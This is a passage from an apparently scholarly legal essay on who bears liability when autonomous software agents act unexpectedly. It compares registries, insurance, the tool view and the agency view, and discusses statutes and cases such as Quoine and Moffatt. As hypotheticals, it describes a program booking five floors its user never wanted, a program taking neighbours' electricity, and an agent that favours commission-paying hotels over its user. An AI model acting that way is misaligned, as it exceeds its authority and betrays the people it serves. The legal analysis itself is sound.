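Karnow insisted that the Registry was not insurance in the traditional sense. Liability insurance pays when someone has a valid tort claim against the policyholder, which requires proximate cause. Policies that cover the owner's own losses exclude certain causes, such as deliberate acts, and the parties then argue about whether an excluded cause was the proximate one. Workers' compensation fits his contrast less well, since it covers injuries at work whether or not anyone was negligent. Huberman describes a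 similar later proposal by Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin for self-driving cars. Manufacturers would fund it, and victims would collect without proving negligence or a defect but would lose the right to sue.

### What the Registry would not cover

Karnow expected some lawsuits to continue. Hotels would sue when the Registry refused a claim, and developers might sue when it refused a certificate. This did not trouble him much, because courts know how to handle disputes over the terms of a policy.

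People outside the network are a harder problem. If Alef takes electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running, the residents may have no claim on the Registry. Karnow hoped this would matter less as networks spread and the power company joined the scheme. He also saw that losses could reach as far as a fall in the share price of a company that makes radar parts, and suggested that the Registry's contracts might cover only "immediate" effects. This limit brings back much of what he was trying to avoid, because asking whether a blackout is an immediate effect of Alef's decision is very close to asking about proximate cause.

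The certificate must also follow a program that rewrites itself and sends pieces of itself to other computers, a problem Karnow compared to nailing Jell-O to the wall. His solution was to certify messages instead of trying to recognise programs. Every message would carry an encrypted tag, certified programs would have to pass the tag on, and each site would reject messages without it. He was thinking of biological viruses, which change parts of their genetic sequence and keep others. The tag would show that a message came from a certified source, but not that the program still behaved as it did when the Registry set the premium. A program assessed for booking hotels could therefore become much riskier while its premium stayed the same.

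The Registry has a different weakness when many programs fail together. Suppose the 10,000 travel programs share a component with a flaw that, once a century, makes 2,000 of them fail in the same weekend. The average is still 20 claims a year, so the premium is still $50. But if the bad weekend comes in the tenth year, the Registry has collected $5 million and owes $40 million. Karnow suggested limiting payments per program, per site or per event, which would protect the Registry at the victims' expense. Asaro warned that catastrophic risks might be uninsurable, and that actuaries might need programs to be more predictable before they could price the risks. By Karnow's reasoning, more predictable programs would be less useful.

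Uncertified programs would cause trouble even if most sites refused them. A victim harmed only by uncertified programs would get nothing. If a certified program had played a small part, the Registry might have to pay for the whole loss, and premiums from developers who had joined would cover damage done by those who hadn't. Rachum-Twaig (2020) agreed with Karnow that existing tort law does not suit autonomous robots, but doubted that compulsory no-fault insurance was an adequate answer.

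### Registers, insurance and product liability since 2017

In its 2017 resolution on robots, known mainly for the idea of "electronic persons", the European Parliament also called for a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and a fund for victims whom no policy covered, a scheme close to Karnow's. The European Commission did not take up the plan. In 2022 it proposed a directive to make causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but it left compulsory insurance for a later review and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

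The EU did change its law on defective products with the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect, if the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption. Like *Summers*, the directive moves the burden of proof but still requires a cause. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a hotel company could not use it to recover the price of its empty rooms.

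Private insurers have come closer to Karnow's design. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, audits software agents against its own standard, certifies them and offers insurance to the businesses behind them. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several established insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI risks from some policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by an AI provider's mistake.

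*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, also returned to the idea of identifying programs. It proposed identifiers for software agents, certificates describing their properties, and ways to link an agent's actions to a person or company. With such a system, the hotel could find out whose program had booked the five floors, but it would still need a legal reason to bill that person.

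## Is the user bound by the program's contract? Kerr's case for agency law

The simplest reason to bill the user would be that she has a contract with the hotel. The hotel would then not have to prove causation or carelessness, because a party to a contract owes the price regardless of fault. But the user never saw the booking, and if the hotel takes reservations by computer, nobody there saw it either. Kerr asked how two parties could have an agreement when neither knew about it.

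Kerr found three obstacles in traditional contract law. Only legal persons can make contracts, and a program isn't one. Even a legal person needs a certain mental capacity, which is why minors can escape many of their contracts. Each side must also freely choose to take on an obligation.

The usual answer to the last point is that courts judge agreement by outward conduct. Kerr accepted this for programs that only pass on what their users have decided. He thought the answer failed once a program made an offer that its user had not known about or predicted, because the user had done nothing that a reasonable person would take as agreement to those terms.

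Samir Chopra of Brooklyn College and Laurence White of Britain's Financial Services Authority thought he gave up too early. In *Artificial Agents*, they distinguished autonomy from unpredictability. A good employee makes decisions that the employer hears about later, if at all, but stays within limits that everyone understands. If a program does the same, someone who puts it to work can reasonably be taken to agree to the ordinary deals it makes. If the travel program had booked one ordinary room for Friday, a court could have found a contract without any new law. The difficulty begins when the program behaves erratically, as with the five floors.

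### Making the program a party

One solution would be to treat the program as a legal person, so that the booking is the program's own contract and the user is not bound by it. Kerr saw no moral case for this, since the programs of his day had no more moral standing than toasters. He also didn't think it was justified by the fact that people may come to regard a program as the one making the offer, much as they say that a chess computer plays chess, because a way of talking may make sense without being a good basis for legislation.

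The remaining argument for legal personhood was commercial convenience, which Kerr thought did not justify the problems it would create. A person with duties and no rights would be odd, and it would be hard to identify that person when a program can rewrite itself or run on several computers with different owners. A register like Karnow's would be expensive, especially across borders, and would still fail to track programs that kept changing. Kerr's most persuasive point was that a few changes to contract law would achieve the same result with less difficulty and expense.

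### Making the program a tool

Legislators preferred the opposite solution, treating whatever the program does as the user's own act. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, drafts model statutes for countries to adopt. Its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, in the edition published by UNCITRAL (1999), deems a message to be the sender's if it came from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically". A message sent by a human on the sender's behalf counts only if the human had authority to send it. Kerr objected that the Model Law sets no such limit for the system. It does protect a sender when the recipient should have known that transmission had introduced an error, but this would not help the travel program's user, because the hotel received exactly what the program sent.

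The American model statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, is more explicit. Under section 14, programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Another section attributes the resulting records to the people using the programs. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can cancel the deal if the program gave her no chance to correct the mistake and she promptly reports it and returns anything she received. Kerr noticed that this rule doesn't cover mistakes made by a person's own program. A traveller who books 100 rooms instead of one may be able to cancel under this rule if she typed the number herself, but not if her program made the error.

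Canada's Uniform Electronic Commerce Act contains a similar one-way rule. On formation, the Uniform Law Conference of Canada's text provides only that a contract may arise "by the interaction of electronic agents", or of an electronic agent and a human. Kerr liked this wording because it has no separate attribution rule and so leaves room to treat a program as an intermediary. But he complained that the drafters, wanting a simple statute, had avoided the question of programs' own mistakes. He found only one proposal that addressed it, an American act on software and information transactions, which recognised no contract if the programs' operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake or the like". The act didn't define "electronic mistake", and only Virginia and Maryland enacted it.

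Kerr opposed applying the tool view without limits, but he conceded that it has a respectable basis. A signature normally binds even someone who hasn't read the contract, because other people rely on signatures. Someone who sends a program out to trade also invites others to rely on it, and she is usually best placed to check on the program.

Kerr's example was a manufacturer's program that monitors stock levels, chooses suppliers and places bids. It bids more urgently as stocks fall, but it also has instructions to save warehouse space and favour certain suppliers. Sooner or later, some combination of these will produce an order that follows logically from the instructions but that nobody wanted. A supplier who realises this may take advantage by accepting it. If a human buyer had made the error, the law of mistake might release the company, since a seller generally can't enforce an offer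 he knows to be a mistake. Kerr thought the tool view would remove this protection, because the order would count as the company's own act and not as a mistake.

That doesn't follow, because an attribution rule settles whose order it is, and people make mistakes in their own orders too. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court applied the law of mistake to trades between programs without treating the programs as agents in law. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had cut off its supply of market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the trades. The court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, and held the exchange liable for cancelling the trades, with one judge dissenting.

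Kerr was wrong about the doctrine, since the law of mistake still applies, but largely right about the practical danger, since that law may not help the traveller much. Under the majority's approach, the traveller would have to show something about the state of mind of whoever programmed the hotel's reservation system, and that person had probably never thought about mistaken bookings of five floors.

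### What Kerr borrowed from agency law

Kerr argued that legislators did not have to choose between treating software as a person and treating it as a tool. Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet they made contracts for their masters and ran much of Roman commerce. Kerr also took a warning from the Roman rules, under which a master could enforce a slave's contract against the other party, but the other party could enforce it against the master only if he had authorised it. An unscrupulous master could therefore send a slave out without authority and decide later whether to enforce the contract.

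Modern agency law has an internal part, covering the duties that principal and agent owe each other, and an external part, covering the principal's position towards outsiders. Kerr borrowed only the external part, because a program can't owe duties. A statute would deem the program an agent for this purpose. The program would not need the capacity to contract for itself, since even a minor may make a contract for an adult that she couldn't make for herself. The principal's intention is the one that matters, and the program only has to convey it.

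He took over four rules:

- Actual authority includes the steps normally needed to carry out what the user has approved. Kerr saw that this could be hard to apply. If a user tells a program to buy shares, may it also borrow the money, and from any lender it finds?
- Apparent authority binds a user who has let others believe that the program was acting for her.
- Ratification lets a user adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards, as if she had approved it from the start.
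- A user can't ratify if the other side didn't know that the program was acting for someone. Kerr hoped this would encourage people to disclose that they were using a program.

Kerr left out the rules on unclear instructions, reasoning that users program their software and so leave no room for ambiguity. That reasoning is outdated because people now give instructions in ordinary English. If a user types "book us somewhere nice near the beach", the program has to choose the price, the dates and the number of rooms. Agency law generally protects a human who acts on a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction, and a modern version of Kerr's statute would need a similar rule. He raised the question of programs that delegate tasks to other programs but didn't resolve it.

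### The five floors under each view

Suppose the five floors contain 100 rooms, each booked for a week at $200 a night. The whole block costs $140,000, and the room the user needed costs $1,400.

| What happened | Tool view | Agency view |
|---|---|---|
| The program books the one room she asked for. | She owes $1,400. | She owes $1,400, because the program had actual authority. |
| It books 100 rooms, and she has paid this hotel for such blocks before. | She owes $140,000. | She owes $140,000, because it had apparent authority. |
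| It books 100 rooms, and nothing she did suggested she wanted them. | She owes $140,000, unless the law of mistake releases her. | She can refuse the block. |
| As in the previous row, but a festival makes the rooms valuable. | She already has a contract for them. | She can ratify, if the hotel knew the program was acting for someone. |

The difference in the third row depends on how a court interprets apparent authority. If a user who gives a program her credit card is vouching for anything it books, the agency view gives the same result as the tool view. Kerr didn't say how much a person represents to others just by using a program.

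Apparent authority also protects people who relied on an impression, but an unattended reservation system forms no impressions. Kerr noticed that this weakens the reliance argument for the tool view, but it weakens his own rule just as much. A court could avoid the problem by asking what a sensible clerk would have believed, and a clerk would surely have questioned a booking of 100 rooms for one traveller.

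But this is almost the same question that Chopra and White would have courts ask under ordinary contract law, where the user isn't bound if the hotel couldn't reasonably think she would agree to such terms. For most bookings, both approaches give the same answer. The main thing agency law adds is ratification, which has a drawback as well as benefits. The user could wait to see whether room prices rise before deciding whether to ratify, which is the same trick the Roman master could use. American agency law lets the hotel withdraw before she ratifies, while an English case of 1889 suggests that it can't, so a legislature following Kerr would have to choose between the two rules.

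### An agent with no rights and no money

Kerr relied on a leading English treatise to answer the objection that a program can't be a legal agent because it can't consent or be sued. According to the treatise, the principal's willingness creates the agent's power, and the agent may not even need to know of it. Chopra and White added that shopping websites already do the work of telephone sales clerks, more reliably, and that courts could judge the websites' abilities by what they do. They conceded that an agent must be of sound mind and understand the nature of the act, a requirement the law would have to adapt for programs.

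The example of the minor doesn't fully support Kerr's argument, because a minor is a legal person with limited capacity and a program is not a legal person at all. The American Law Institute, whose restatements strongly influence American judges, rejected the idea of treating programs as agents in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). It described programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. This is a good reason for courts not to apply agency law to programs on their own initiative, but a weaker objection to Kerr, who accepted that existing law didn't cover programs and wanted a statute.

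Recovering the money is a more serious difficulty. When a human agent exceeds his authority, the outsider can usually sue him for implicitly promising that he had it, but the hotel can't collect $140,000 from a program. Chopra and White thought losing this remedy would matter little in practice, since people rarely bring such claims, and suggested that the outsider might sue the program's designer under product liability law. But product liability law rarely covers lost revenue alone. The hotel will probably bear the loss itself unless it can show that the user or designer was negligent and that the law allows recovery of purely financial loss.

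A program has no assets, but a court may sometimes treat the company that supplies it as the agent instead. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to sue a supplier of hiring software as the agent of the employers who used it. The case concerns discrimination law, so it doesn't settle who must pay for hotel rooms that a program books.

Chopra and White treated the choice between the views as a question of who should bear the risk of erratic behaviour, and left it to economists. The hotel example suggests a partial answer. The user can choose her program and limit what it may spend, and the hotel can email her if it notices a strange order. If the order looks ordinary, only the user could have prevented the loss, so she should pay, but the hotel could have prevented the loss from an absurd order with an email.

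### The law on automated contracts since 1999

The statutes that Kerr criticised are still in force in many places. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. A federal statute of 2000 also upholds contracts made by programs if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it sets no test for when that is so. The question now concerns ordinary shoppers, because OpenAI's personal software agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts their users connect, as *Fortune* reported in December 2026 in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...".

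UNCITRAL kept its view of software as a tool in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. Under the law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome doesn't change the attribution. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

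Yet Article 8 sets the kind of limit Kerr wanted. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The hotel should have known that the user didn't expect the program to book five floors, so she would probably not be bound. If the program had booked two rooms instead of one, the hotel would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, and she would have to pay for both. Article 8 thus comes close to the result under agency law without requiring anyone to pretend that a program has authority.

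As with foreseeability in tort, the first condition could become harder to meet as people learn how programs fail. Article 8 is also optional, so a country can adopt the attribution rule without the limit, the combination Kerr warned against. UNCITRAL records that the drafters thought existing law could deal with unexpected actions and feared a special rule might interfere with it.

Businesses can settle the matter between themselves because their agreement overrides Article 8. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. Agreed terms suit regular trading partners better than a traveller whose program deals with a hotel once.

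In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2025) used the internal part of agency law, which Kerr set aside, to examine whether software agents will be loyal to their users and stay within their discretion. He doubted that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement would work on programs that act very fast and whose decisions are hard to interpret. A travel program that favours hotels that pay its developer commission may never exceed its authority, in which case Kerr's rules would bind the user to every booking.

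Contract rules also don't decide who is liable for other kinds of harm. An employer can be vicariously liable for an accident caused by a driver's speeding, even if it never authorised him to speed. The 2024 model law likewise leaves liability to other rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a reduced bereavement fare could be claimed after buying the ticket. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded about C$650 in damages, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The customer won on negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had authority to offer the fare.
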